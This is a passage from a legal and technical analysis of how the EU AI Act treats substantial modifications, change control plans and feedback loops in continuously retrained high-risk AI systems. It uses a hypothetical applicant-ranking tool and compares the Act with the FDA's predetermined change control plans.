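The recital and the definition also differ on how a change must affect compliance. The recital calls for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance, and gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The definition applies only when compliance "is affected". Suppose that by June the provider has not measured how the model scores people with career breaks. Under the recital, it would have to reassess the tool unless it could rule out an effect on compliance, whereas the definition would let it carry on until somebody showed an effect. The provider would therefore have a reason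 not to measure those scores.

A workable reading is that a change affects compliance when the provider can no longer rely on the tests and descriptions in its original assessment. If these put the deduction for a career break at about 5 points, a deduction of 12 would qualify, whether or not it was unlawful. "Affected" has to cover more than breaches, because a provider whose system breaches the requirements has to correct it, and a new assessment would only confirm the failure. The rule is useful when a system may still comply but the old evidence no longer proves it. On this reading, the definition and the recital have similar meanings.

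CERRE's paper proposes criteria for future guidance. Compliance would probably be affected if a change:

- adds functions that create or increase risks;
- significantly affects how well the system does its job; or
- significantly affects other qualities, such as bias, robustness or how easily people can interpret the system.

Schnurr would back these with numerical thresholds where feasible. The Act's definition does not include the word "significantly". Adding it would exclude trivial changes, but would also make it easier for providers to dismiss a shift of a few points as too small to count.

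### Drift, retraining and replaced models

The definition refers to a change to the system and does not require that anyone chose to make it. A model that updates its own weights could therefore undergo a substantial modification without the provider knowing. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the evolution of an AI system has in principle no legal implications, but providers of high-risk systems should anticipate such developments in their risk management, and a substantial modification may require a new assessment.

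Whether a learned change counts as a substantial modification therefore depends on the limits the provider set. CERRE's paper also takes the view that learned changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. Suppose the ranking tool's limits allow the average score of people with career breaks to fall at most 5 points below its January level. From January to June, the tool deducts 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 12 points from their scores. In May the average is 6 points below its January level, so the tool has exceeded the limit, although no single retraining moved the average by more than 2 points. Nobody chose this result, but the initial assessment did not allow for it, so Article 43(4) requires a new assessment. The article does not state whether recruiters may keep using the May model in the meantime.

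The definition of a substantial modification does not apply to a locked model that becomes less accurate because the world around it changes, however inaccurate it becomes. Only the duties to monitor and correct the system can address this decline.

Routine retraining is difficult to classify because a provider can plan it without planning its result. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's personnel department periodically retrains a screening tool on the latest twelve months of applications, and the tool's performance shifts slightly between demographic groups. Schnurr does not decide whether this is a substantial modification. Planning the retraining is not enough to avoid one, because the exception in Article 43(4) refers to performance. The provider must have determined in advance how far the results for different groups may move. Otherwise, the exception would cover any model the retraining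 produced, including one that the provider would never have put on the market.

In Schnurr's example, a provider replaces the general-purpose model inside a screening tool with a newer version, which significantly affects the tool's accuracy. Because replacing a model is not learning, the provider can only argue that it foresaw the change. It may well have known that its supplier would release a successor, but it could not have tested a model that did not yet exist. The replacement is therefore probably a substantial modification, unless the initial assessment had set conditions for it.

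The European Commission treats all versions of a general-purpose model that a company develops from the same large pre-training run as one model, even if the company markets a later version as new. This rule concerns the model maker's duties and does not settle whether a system that uses the model has been substantially modified. A new version can legally count as the same model and still change every score in the ranking tool.

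Under the other rule, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Endal and colleagues object that some changes need little computing power but greatly alter a model's behaviour. Monthly retraining on a few thousand shortlists would never come near such a threshold. Endal and colleagues also cite Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg, who count fine-tuning (training an existing model further on specialised data) among the substantial changes. If the provider starts each month from the previous month's weights, its retraining is a kind of fine-tuning.

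### Deployers, connected systems and oversight arrangements

Under Article 25(1)(b), deployers and other third parties take on the provider's obligations if "they make a substantial modification" to a high-risk system and it remains high-risk (the European Commission's *Article 25* page summarises the rule, and activeMind.legal's *Article 25* page gives the exact words). For the retail chain, this would mean assessing a model whose weights and training data it cannot see.

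The provider, not the chain, makes the modification, even though the ranking tool learns from every shortlist the chain's recruiters make. The provider designed the learning process, selects the data, trains the model and releases it, while the chain only uses the tool as the instructions describe. This is true even if the recruiters' prejudices caused the 12-point deduction.

If the retailer's personnel department in CERRE's example retrains the tool itself, and the vendor's assessment did not cover this, the retailer, as deployer, is responsible for any substantial modification that results. Schnurr's clearest case is a retailer that starts using the tool to evaluate its own employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. These changes are likely to be substantial if the initial assessment did not cover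 them.

He leaves open the case of a retailer that changes the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page. No code or training data changes, but different people reach the shortlist. The fairest answer is that a deployer that only chooses from the settings on offer should not become a provider, because the vendor should have assessed the settings it offers.

A contract cannot settle who the provider is in these cases. Article 25 allows contracts to allocate obligations differently when a company puts its own name on a system, but makes no such exception for substantial modifications. The original provider must give the new one the necessary information, technical access and help. But CERRE's paper points out that the Act does not appear to require the new provider to tell the original one about the modification. The original provider might therefore keep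 sending monthly updates to a tool that no longer works as the provider assumes.

The problem is harder when one system relies on another's output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate surgical patients' risk of death or major complications. A second system monitors patients on the ward and uses that estimate to set its alarm thresholds, which are looser for low-risk patients so that alarms don't overwhelm staff. The provider of the first system recalibrates it on a larger and more recent group of patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. The update is probably not a substantial modification, because a change control plan covers it. But the ward system's thresholds were set for the old estimates, so it may now miss patients who are getting worse.

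Nobody has changed the ward system, so on the usual reading it has not undergone a substantial modification either. The combination has become more dangerous, although neither system needs a new assessment. The definition applies to one AI system at a time, and Schnurr asks who should be responsible for the combination but does not answer. Treating the hospital as the provider of a larger system would make someone responsible for the combination, but it would place the heaviest duties on the party that knows least about the models.

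Schnurr also lists changes to human oversight arrangements as changes that can affect compliance. This is clearly right when the provider changes the software, for example by removing the control that lets an overseer move applicants up the list. If the retail chain instead hands oversight to an untrained junior employee, it may breach its own duty to assign competent people, but the AI system has not changed.

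Retraining can weaken oversight even if the oversight arrangements stay the same, because the overseer may no longer know what the model does well or badly. If Article 14 requires a design that keeps oversight effective throughout use, this loss of knowledge alone can affect compliance. Retraining could then be a substantial modification even if the new model were more accurate and fairer than the old one. Tests of accuracy and bias would not reveal the problem. To keep retraining from counting as a substantial modification on this ground, the provider would have to include in its initial assessment how it will keep the overseer informed.

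### Broad and narrow initial assessments

Since the test compares each change with the initial assessment, providers partly set their own threshold. CERRE's paper calls this a strategic choice, because it also determines who has to do the reassessment later.

How soon the ranking tool leaves its permitted range depends on how wide that range is. With a permitted fall of 2 points in the average score of people with career breaks, the tool would have left the range in March. With 5 points, it does so in May, and with 15 points, the same drift would still leave it within the range in June. A narrow range is easier to justify at the outset, but it leads to more reassessments and makes a deployer that retrains or reconfigures the tool more likely to become a provider. A broad range spares both companies these burdens, but applicants lose the protection of a new assessment.

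An assessment can be only as broad as the range within which the provider can show that the tool would meet the requirements. A permitted fall of 15 points would allow a deduction of 20 for a career break, which would be hard to defend as adequate control of bias. The provider also can't say that the model may change in whatever way it learns from recruiters' choices, because then the provider has not pre-determined anything.

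A vague intended purpose does not help the provider either. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, providers should describe a system's scope and intended use without ambiguity. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything, then under the draft its intended purpose will include high-risk uses unless the provider's documents and marketing consistently exclude them. The draft is about classification, but it notes that the intended purpose also matters for judging compliance. A provider that claims more uses therefore has more to assess.

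The need for oversight is a further limit, because an overseer learns little about the current version from a statement that a group's average score may be up to 15 points lower than in January.

The main weakness is again that the provider assesses itself. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, might later find the range too wide, but by then the tool may have ranked thousands of people. Schnurr recommends generally keeping routine changes outside the regime and suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

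### Systems already on the market

Article 111(2) sets a different test for older systems, "significant changes in their designs". The European Commission repeats this phrase in its draft guidelines without explaining it. In its answers to frequently asked questions, the Commission instead refers to systems that are "significantly modified", which sounds closer to a substantial modification and doesn't mention design.

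However, the two tests cannot be the same. An older system may never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, so there is nothing to show which changes the provider foresaw. The legislators also used different wording, although the term "substantial modification" was available to them.

The argument that monthly retraining does not change a system's design depends on treating the weights as separate from the design. The weights determine nearly everything the system does, so a large enough change in them is arguably a change in design. But the argument fits ordinary language better, because an engineer who retrains a model on new data with the same procedure would not usually claim to have redesigned it.

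Even so, it does not exempt everything a learning system might do. Suppose a ranking tool was first sold in November 2027. If the provider began to train it on performance reviews as well as shortlists, or rewarded it for predicting how long people stay in the job, the training procedure would change, and so would the design. Adding a memory would also change the design. Monthly retraining on shortlists would probably not count, even if the model ended up ranking people very differently. This result is hard to defend from an applicant's point of view, because two identical tools that drift in the same way could be under different rules if one went on sale a few months before the other.

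CERRE's paper recommends EU guidance on software changes in medical devices as a model for defining substantial modifications. That guidance was written for a transitional rule on older devices and explains, with examples and a flowchart, which changes to them are "significant". It may therefore be an even better model for Article 111(2).

### The Commission's promised guidelines

The Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but they had not appeared by late November 2026. The Commission's *Article 96* page gives no deadline for them, although the 2026 amendments set one of 1 August 2027 for separate guidelines on how the Act fits with product safety laws. The Commission mentioned in a footnote to the May draft that it was preparing guidelines on Article 25, which will explain when a deployer or other third party becomes a provider.

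The closest available guidance is on the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products and defines a substantial modification in almost the same way as the AI Act. The European Commission published this guidance on 27 July 2026 (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). It covers the term and includes 67 practical examples. According to CERRE's paper, the question in an earlier draft was whether an update brings new risks, or greater risks than the original risk assessment anticipated, for example by enabling new kinds of attack.

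Schnurr considers the method more useful for the AI Act than the thresholds, because the guidance deals only with cybersecurity. The ranking tool's provider cannot use it to determine whether a 7-point fall in one group's average score affects compliance. The Commission may answer that question before the tool goes on sale in January 2028, but the provider has to choose its permitted range while designing the tool.

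## Change control plans: the FDA model and its European counterparts

To keep monthly retraining from counting as a substantial modification, the provider of the ranking tool has to describe and limit the changes in advance. The most developed model for this comes from American medical device law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The plan lists the changes the manufacturer may make later and the tests each change must pass. A manufacturer that keeps to the plan can update the device without applying to the FDA again.

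### From discussion paper to statute

The FDA used to approve only locked algorithms and review each significant update separately. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) pointed out that this gave up a main advantage of machine learning, the ability to improve a model by training it on data from patients treated after approval.

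In April 2019 the FDA proposed a different approach in a discussion paper. A manufacturer would submit a list of the changes it expected to make, called pre-specifications, and an "algorithm change protocol" explaining how it would keep the device safe and effective. Feng and colleagues noted that the paper contained no specific designs for the protocol, and that manufacturers would benefit from listing as many changes as the FDA allowed.

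Congress gave change control plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains that a change that would normally need a new application does not need one if it is consistent with a plan the FDA has approved or cleared. The agency may also require performance standards for the changes, labelling that keeps the device safe to use as it changes, and notification if the device does not work as intended under the plan.

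The FDA issued this guidance in draft in April 2023, finalised it in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The reissue covers the content of a plan, the FDA's review of it, labelling and quality duties, and the changes that still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's page *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes the same three-part plan as the 2024 text. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may propose another approach that satisfies the statute.

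### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change with the reason for it and the performance the changed device should reach. The FDA recommends including a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a group of patients for whom there was previously too little data. The changes must keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to update the device, and whether every customer will get the same version or the device will adapt to each hospital.

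The second part is the modification protocol, which covers four subjects for each change:

- how the manufacturer collects data and keeps test data separate from training data;
- how it retrains the model, and what triggers retraining;
- how it tests the result, with pass criteria set in advance; and
- how it releases the update, informs users and monitors the device afterwards.

The tests should compare the new version with both the original device and the last modified version.

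In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer compares the device with each change to the unmodified device and weighs the benefits and risks, including the risk of bias. The manufacturer also assesses how the changes affect one another and what their combined effect is, because several individually harmless changes could otherwise produce a device that nobody had assessed as a whole.

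In one of the guidance's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer wants to retrain a monitor that sounds an alarm when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, so that it gives fewer false alarms. The plan permits this if false alarms fall significantly and sensitivity, the share of real emergencies that the monitor detects, stays within a set margin of the original device's. The manufacturer can release a retrained model that meets these conditions directly to hospitals. If the model also turns out to predict instability before it begins, the manufacturer cannot add that claim under the plan, because the plan contains no method for testing it.

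In another example, the plan lists retraining software that recommends ventilator settings as a planned change, but the manufacturer finds that it has to use a different reference standard (the method for deciding the right answer) from the one in the protocol. It needs a new submission because a plan fixes the method as well as the result. Likewise, if the ranking tool's plan relied on a panel of three recruiters to judge test applications, the provider could not replace them with one recruiter in June and still be following the plan.

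Departing from a plan would generally make the device "adulterated and misbranded" under US law, and the FDA can respond with seizure or an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

### Automatic updates, failed tests, rollback and notice

The guidance covers both automatic updates, which the FDA also calls continuous learning, and manual updates, which require a person to review or decide something. The FDA is more cautious about automatic updates. It "will consider" plans for them, but describes the area as evolving and advises manufacturers to discuss their plans with the agency before applying. It also suggests limiting the range of automatic updates. The ranking tool's overnight replacement would be a manual update if a member of the provider's staff has to approve the new model first, and an automatic one if not.

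The protocol should state that if a change fails its tests and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer will record the failure and not make the change. The manufacturer may test again if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, such as a fault in the test equipment. Without that condition, a manufacturer could repeat a test until a bad model passed by luck.

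The guidance gives rollback much less attention. Among dozens of questions for manufacturers to consider, an appendix lists whether they will have criteria or a plan for returning devices to an earlier version, "if applicable". The guidance gives no example of a rollback rule. A plan can therefore set strict tests for releasing an update but remain vague about withdrawing one that passed them and then performed badly in hospitals.

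The labelling should state that the device has a change control plan and that updates may change its performance, inputs or use. The FDA recommends that manufacturers update the labelling as they make changes, with a summary of current performance, the data behind the change and how they will inform users, for example through a version history. The appendix also includes questions about whether users can read the new labelling before an update or opt out of it, and whether the manufacturer will rerun earlier patients' data and report clinically significant differences. An employer would benefit from a similar rerun, because recruiters should know before they fill a vacancy if the June model would have put last week's rejected applicants near the top.

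### One device with a plan

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* describes this type of software as giving doctors additional information when they refer a patient, so Fibresolve does not make the diagnosis alone.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports on version 2, which the company developed under its plan. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software falls back on version 1.

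The plan required version 2 to meet the original device's fixed minimums, which were a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. (Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the software classifies correctly.) Version 2 also had to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1 on either measure.

The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 had a sensitivity of 44.6% and a specificity of 88.0%, compared with 41.0% and 86.6% for version 1. Version 2 passed, though the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. For patients whose lungs still worked fairly well, both versions had a sensitivity of 11.8%, so the new data did not help with the mild cases that are hardest to detect.

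This is good evidence that version 2 is not much worse than version 1, but the study comes from the manufacturer and reuses the original trial's patients. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that it is not a new independent validation. The 10-point margin is also wide. A version that found only 32% of patients with the disease would still have been within that margin of version 1 and above the fixed 30% minimum. If the company compared each later version only with its predecessor, that minimum would be the only lasting limit on sensitivity.

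Accounts differ on the date of the plan. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues treat it as part of the device's original authorisation, which they date to 2024. The FDA's database lists a separate clearance on 7 November 2025 for "Fibresolve (with PCCP)", where PCCP is the agency's abbreviation for a change control plan. The FDA's letter confirms that this review covered the plan.

Fibresolve does not learn in use. The company trained the new component on the same group of patients as version 1, then tested and released it as a finished product. The device shows that a change control plan can work for a single, well-defined upgrade, which is much easier to plan for than a model that changes every month in response to its users.

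### How common plans are

Most AI devices still have no change control plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised in 2024, of which 28 (16.7%) had a plan. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. More than 1,247 AI devices had been authorised by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, but most were authorised before the final guidance, so the 2024 share cannot simply be applied to all of them.

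The 2024 count does not separate automatic from manual updates, so it does not show how many devices may learn in use. The FDA's database entry for Fibresolve shows that the device has an authorised plan, but not whether its updates are automatic. The agency's caution about automatic updates suggests that few plans allow them. American experience is therefore more useful for learning how to approve planned upgrades than how to supervise continuous learning.

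### What the AI Act requires instead

Two provisions of the AI Act together cover part of what a change control plan covers, though the Act has no document by that name. Under Annex IV point 2(f), the technical documentation that the provider keeps for the authorities must describe in detail any pre-determined changes and their effect on performance, along with the technical solutions that keep the system in continuous compliance with the Act's requirements. Under Article 13(3)(c), the instructions for use, which go to the deployer, must also describe the pre-determined changes.

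| Item | FDA plan | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Planned changes | A list of specific changes, each with a reason and a performance target | A detailed description of changes to the system and its performance |
| Tests | Data, methods and pass criteria for each change | Technical solutions that ensure continuous compliance, with no set form of test |
| Risks | An assessment of each change and of all changes together | General risk management under Article 9, with no separate assessment of the plan |
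| Failed test | The manufacturer records the failure and does not make the change | No specific rule |
| Rollback | A question for the manufacturer to consider | No specific rule |
| Notice to users | Labelling mentions the plan and reflects each relevant change | Instructions describe the pre-determined changes |
| Reviewer before launch | The FDA | The provider alone for most Annex III systems, and a notified body for many medical devices |
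| Effect on human oversight | No express assessment | Indirectly included, because oversight is one of the Act's requirements |

The biggest difference is that the FDA reviews the manufacturer's plan, while the ranking tool's provider assesses itself. The FDA must be satisfied with each modification before it authorises the plan. If problems remain, it may authorise the device without one, so a manufacturer can be denied permission to make changes and still sell the locked product. The ranking tool's provider does not face that risk. The FDA may also refuse an applicant who ignores its detailed recommendations, even though they are not binding. The Act's shorter requirements are binding, but nobody outside the company checks compliance before launch.

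That could change for recruitment tools. Article 43(6) allows the European Commission to bring other Annex III systems under assessment by a notified body, according to the wording on the Commission's page, which predates the 2026 amendments. The Commission must consider how well self-assessment prevents risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. Evidence that providers were setting very wide limits for learning systems would be a good reason to use this power.

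The AI Act goes further than the FDA's guidance on human oversight. The FDA wants users to know about changes in performance, and the appendix to its guidance includes the question of whether a change calls for testing how clinicians use the device. But the FDA does not ask manufacturers to show that a doctor who knew the old version can still recognise the new version's mistakes. Annex IV refers to continuous compliance with the Act's requirements, which include human oversight under Article 14. A provider that documents how it will keep the model accurate, but not how it will keep oversight effective, has therefore left out part of the Annex IV description.

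This partly closes the gap in Article 43(4), which does not mention assessing changes or their effect on oversight. Annex IV refers to "technical" solutions, which clearly include a screen that shows the old and new rankings side by side but may not include a training session for the overseer. The provider would be wise to document both, since it has to describe its oversight measures in the instructions anyway.

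The Act is weaker on notice of changes that have already happened. Article 13(3)(c) lets the retail chain learn in January, for example, that a group's average score may fall by up to 5 points, but it does not expressly require the provider to report in June that the average has fallen by 4. The FDA's recommendation to update the labelling after a change covers this better, and the ranking tool's provider could follow it without waiting for a European rule.

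### Medical devices in Europe

The closest European counterpart to FDA review is the assessment of medical devices that need a notified body. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, the assessment already required by device law also covers the Act's requirements, so a notified body can examine the pre-determined changes along with the rest of the file. MDCG 2025-6, a non-binding set of questions and answers from June 2025, explains how the two laws fit together but does not create an FDA-style plan. The Medical Device Coordination Group, which brings together the national device authorities, issued it jointly with the AI Board, the equivalent group for the AI Act.

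Under medical device law, a manufacturer generally has to tell its notified body about planned substantial changes and may need approval before making them. The AI Act exempts changes that the manufacturer pre-determined, but those changes can still need approval under device law. The exemption is therefore of little use to a manufacturer that retrains its system every month unless device law has a matching one.

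In December 2025, the European Commission proposed revising the EU's two medical device regulations to allow predetermined change control plans. A manufacturer could agree a plan with its notified body and then make the changes it covers without seeking further approval for each one. The proposal would also move medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, as the 2026 amendments did with machinery. Most of the Act's high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would then no longer apply to them directly. Parliament and the Council must adopt the revision before it can take effect.

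One change would strengthen oversight of devices by giving them a proper change control plan with an outside reviewer, but the other would weaken it by removing Annex IV's link between planned changes and human oversight, unless legislators put an equivalent into device law. Neither change would help job applicants, because recruitment tools would stay under self-assessment.

### How small losses add up

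A plan can have strict tests and still allow a system to get steadily worse. Suppose the ranking tool's accuracy is 90% in January, and each monthly update may lose at most 0.5 percentage points against the previous version. Twelve updates could all pass and still reduce accuracy to 84%. If the provider instead compared every update with the January model, the same 0.5-point limit would keep accuracy at or above 89.5%, apart from measurement error.

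Drug researchers call this kind of decline "bio-creep". It can happen when they test each new drug against the most recent one and accept it if it is not much worse. Feng and colleagues examined whether the same thing would happen to medical software, where the danger is greater because updates are quick and easy to release.

In their simulations, a manufacturer repeatedly proposed new versions of a diagnostic model, and an automatic rule decided which to approve. An update was acceptable if it was no more than 5 points worse on either sensitivity or specificity and better on at least one. The researchers compared several approval rules and ran each simulation 50 times.

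In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current model on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated with each update. A single update could look like a reasonable trade, but after two updates both measures were 1.25 points lower. In the second simulation, the proposals improved at first and then alternately got worse and better. The table gives the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

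| What the rule compares each update with | Proposals get steadily worse | Proposals get better and worse |
|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| The current version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| The original version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Every version approved so far | 77.8% | 79.9% |

In the first simulation, comparing updates only with the current version lowered sensitivity by about 7 points, and specificity by a similar amount, after only about nine approved updates. Comparing them with the original version prevented nearly all of this decline. But in the second simulation, the same rule allowed much of the improvement to be lost, because a model that had become much better than the original could get worse again and still pass.

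The rule in the last row did well in both simulations. It requires each update to be acceptable against every version approved so far, and limits the expected number of mistaken approvals over a period. But it would also make patients wait longer for a better model. In another simulation, the manufacturer retrained the model on a growing body of data, and its proposals were mostly improvements. Average sensitivity over the whole period was 92.2% when every update was approved and 82.5% under this rule, although both ended at about 95%.

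These results come from simulations in which the manufacturer can measure whether the model was right, and most of them assume that the patient population stays the same. When Feng and colleagues made the relative quality of the models change over time, even the cautious rule approved updates that were worse on average but looked better at certain moments. Average sensitivity over the period was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% when no updates were allowed. The follow-up study, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier method controls errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

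Recruitment is unlikely to meet that condition. A retail chain hires many temporary staff before Christmas, and a model that learned from November's shortlists might do well in December and badly in February. A test on December's applications would not reveal the problem. The provider therefore needs test applications from different times of year and for different kinds of job, as well as a fixed baseline.

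### A plan for the applicant-ranking tool

A short plan for the ranking tool could use the FDA's three parts. The numbers here are invented, and neither the Act nor the FDA prescribes them.

**Description of modifications.** On the first day of each month, the provider may replace the model with one it has retrained on the previous month's shortlists. The purpose, the types of data and the training procedure stay the same, and every customer gets the same version. The plan does not cover adding a memory, using performance reviews, or replacing a supplier's language model.

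**Modification protocol.** The provider keeps 2,000 past applications that it never uses for training. Without seeing the tool's scores, a panel of three experienced recruiters has judged which of these applicants deserve an interview. Accuracy is the share of applications on which the tool and the panel agree. A new model must meet all the limits in the table.

| Measure | January model | Lowest level compared with January | Lowest level compared with the previous model |
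|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 1 point lower | 0.5 points lower |
| Average score of people with career breaks | 58 | 5 points lower | 2 points lower |
| Average score of people who trained abroad | 61 | 5 points lower | 2 points lower |

To protect later gains, accuracy must also be no more than 1 point below that of the best model released so far. If a model released in April reaches 93%, the minimum rises from 89% to 92%.

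**Impact assessment.** The provider examines whether the permitted changes, taken together, could harm any group or make the tool harder to oversee. Two working days before each release, it sends the overseer a half-page note and the old and new rankings for ten sample vacancies. If the old and new top 20 share fewer than 15 applicants on average, the provider holds the release until the overseer has reviewed the differences with it. Twice a year, recruiters take a test with ten deliberate errors. If they catch fewer than eight on average, the provider retrains the tool only once a quarter until the results improve.

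**Rollback rule.** The provider checks the live results every week and acts as follows:

1. If a new model fails a limit before release, the previous model stays in use and the provider looks for the cause.
2. If a released model goes outside a limit, the provider restores the last model that passed within one working day, after testing it on current applications.
3. If the older model fails as well, the provider turns off scoring, and recruiters read applications in order of arrival.
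4. The provider does not train on shortlists made with the faulty model until it has checked them, and it tells the overseer which open vacancies the model ranked, so that recruiters can look at those applications again.

With these limits, the provider would have caught the growing deduction for career breaks in May, when the new model would have passed the comparison with its predecessor but failed the one with the January model. Earlier models would have passed both. The April model would have stayed in use, and the provider would have had to explain the trend before releasing another.

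The plan still has weaknesses. It would have let the April model deduct 9 points for a career break, and a fixed baseline does not correct the 5 points that the January model already deducted. The provider would have to justify both figures in its initial assessment. A loss of 0.5 points in accuracy is only ten of the 2,000 test applications, which could be due to chance, so the protocol also needs a statistical test.

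The test applications will also go out of date, and a provider that uses them every month may gradually tailor its models to them. In its appendix, the FDA asks manufacturers how they will guard against such tailoring when they reuse test data. The provider could replace a quarter of the applications each year, but old and new results would not be comparable unless it kept the January model itself, not just its score, and ran it on each new set.

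### Periodic reassessment

A monthly test finds only the problems that the provider thought to measure. A periodic check on accumulated small updates, as CERRE's paper suggests, would be an additional safeguard. Schnurr presents it as an option for the European Commission's AI Office to consider if exempting individual updates would otherwise weaken the rules. He warns that its benefits have to be weighed against the extra compliance burden, but does not estimate the cost or say how often the check should happen.

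Feng and colleagues reached a similar idea through statistics. Their cautious rules cannot limit errors indefinitely without considerably slowing good updates, so they suggest that experts could do a thorough analysis every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between. A provider that retrains its tool monthly would produce about 24 models in two years, so one year seems a more reasonable maximum interval between reviews.

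How much work the reassessment takes depends mainly on what the provider has kept. If it has stored the January model, the test results and the notes to the overseer, it can compare the current tool with the original in a few days' work. Without them, it may be unable to reconstruct how the tool changed. The reassessment should concentrate on what the monthly tests leave out, such as whether the limits still make sense, whether the test applications resemble current ones, and whether the overseer still understands the tool correctly.

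## Feedback loops between a system's outputs and its later training data

A change control plan can keep a provider from releasing a bad model, but it does not change what the next model learns from. The provider of the ranking tool retrains it every month on shortlists that recruiters made while looking at the tool's ranking. If the March model places people with career breaks too low, recruiters read and shortlist fewer of them, and the April model learns from those shortlists. Article 15 covers this kind of feedback loop.

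### The wording of Article 15(4)

The last subparagraph of Article 15(4) of the EU AI Act covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that "continue to learn". Providers must develop these systems to "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing ...", and must address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures".

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, take the rule to cover online learning, which is continuous, as opposed to offline learning, in which a provider trains a model once on a fixed dataset. They warn that newly collected training data may stop representing the population and reinforce the model's existing bias. Monthly retraining on shortlists carries the same danger, which is a reason to count it as learning too.

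The subparagraph does not mention locked models, but Nolte and colleagues argue that providers of these models may still have to address feedback loops under Article 15(1), because a locked model can change the world around it and become less accurate as a result. Point 2(f) of the European Commission's *Article 10* page, on training data, also requires providers to examine their data for bias, especially where outputs influence later inputs. This requirement is not limited to systems that continue to learn, so a provider that denied its tool learns would still have to check each month's shortlists for the loop.

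Locking a model stops it from learning more bias but preserves any bias it has already learned. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) examined a recruiting system whose model went 27 months without retraining. Throughout that time, women were under-represented among the candidates it recommended, possibly because the model had learned from a period when recruiters still saw candidates' names and photos in the search results.

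The phrase "possibly biased" sets a low threshold, so a provider cannot wait for proof of bias. But the Act does not define bias. *Bias in algorithms* (2022), a report by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), distinguishes bias in the sense of discrimination from statistical bias, a systematic difference between an estimate and the true value. A tool that undervalued experience in small firms would be statistically biased, although the law does not protect people who have worked in small firms. The law does not protect people with career breaks as such either, but women take more of these breaks, so the tool's deduction for them could be indirect discrimination against women. The statistical meaning suits an article about accuracy and robustness better, and under it the provider does not have to guess in advance which group a loop will harm.

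"Input" must include training data here, even though the Act defines input data and training data separately, because otherwise the rule would miss the main way a system learns from its own outputs. It is less clear whether the rule covers loops that pass through the outside world. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) lists five kinds of loop, in which decisions affect who enters the process, people's real qualities, the observed features, the outcomes, or the model itself through its training data. Only the last kind stays largely within the system.

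Hiring also has the other kinds of feedback loop. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) simulated shortlisting by three language models and found that they favoured CVs they had written. If applicants respond by using the same model as the employer, its style could become entrenched over repeated rounds of hiring, even if nobody retrains the screening model. Nolte and colleagues note that recital 67 of the Act describes feedback loops much as machine learning research does, where the term includes changes in people's behaviour. Article 15(4) does not require a direct route from output to input, so it probably covers these loops too, provided the system continues to learn.

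The words "as far as possible" sound stricter than Article 15(1), which requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. Nolte and colleagues treat the appropriate level as a general principle that paragraph 4 makes more specific. The duty is still not absolute, because Article 8 takes account of a system's purpose and the state of the art, and Article 9 allows some residual risk. So what is possible depends on which remedies exist and what they cost, and the Act doesn't specify any. Nolte and colleagues also note that researchers usually study biased feedback as a problem of fairness, not robustness. A provider that ran only standard robustness tests, such as adding spelling mistakes to CVs, would learn nothing about the feedback loop.

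### How a small difference grows

The best-known analysis of such a loop, *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), models a police force that uses records of past crime to decide where to send its officers. In the simplest version, one officer covers two districts, A and B. An urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every recorded crime in B. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back, and patrols the district of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The district with more recorded crime is therefore more likely to be patrolled, and only the patrolled district can produce a new record.

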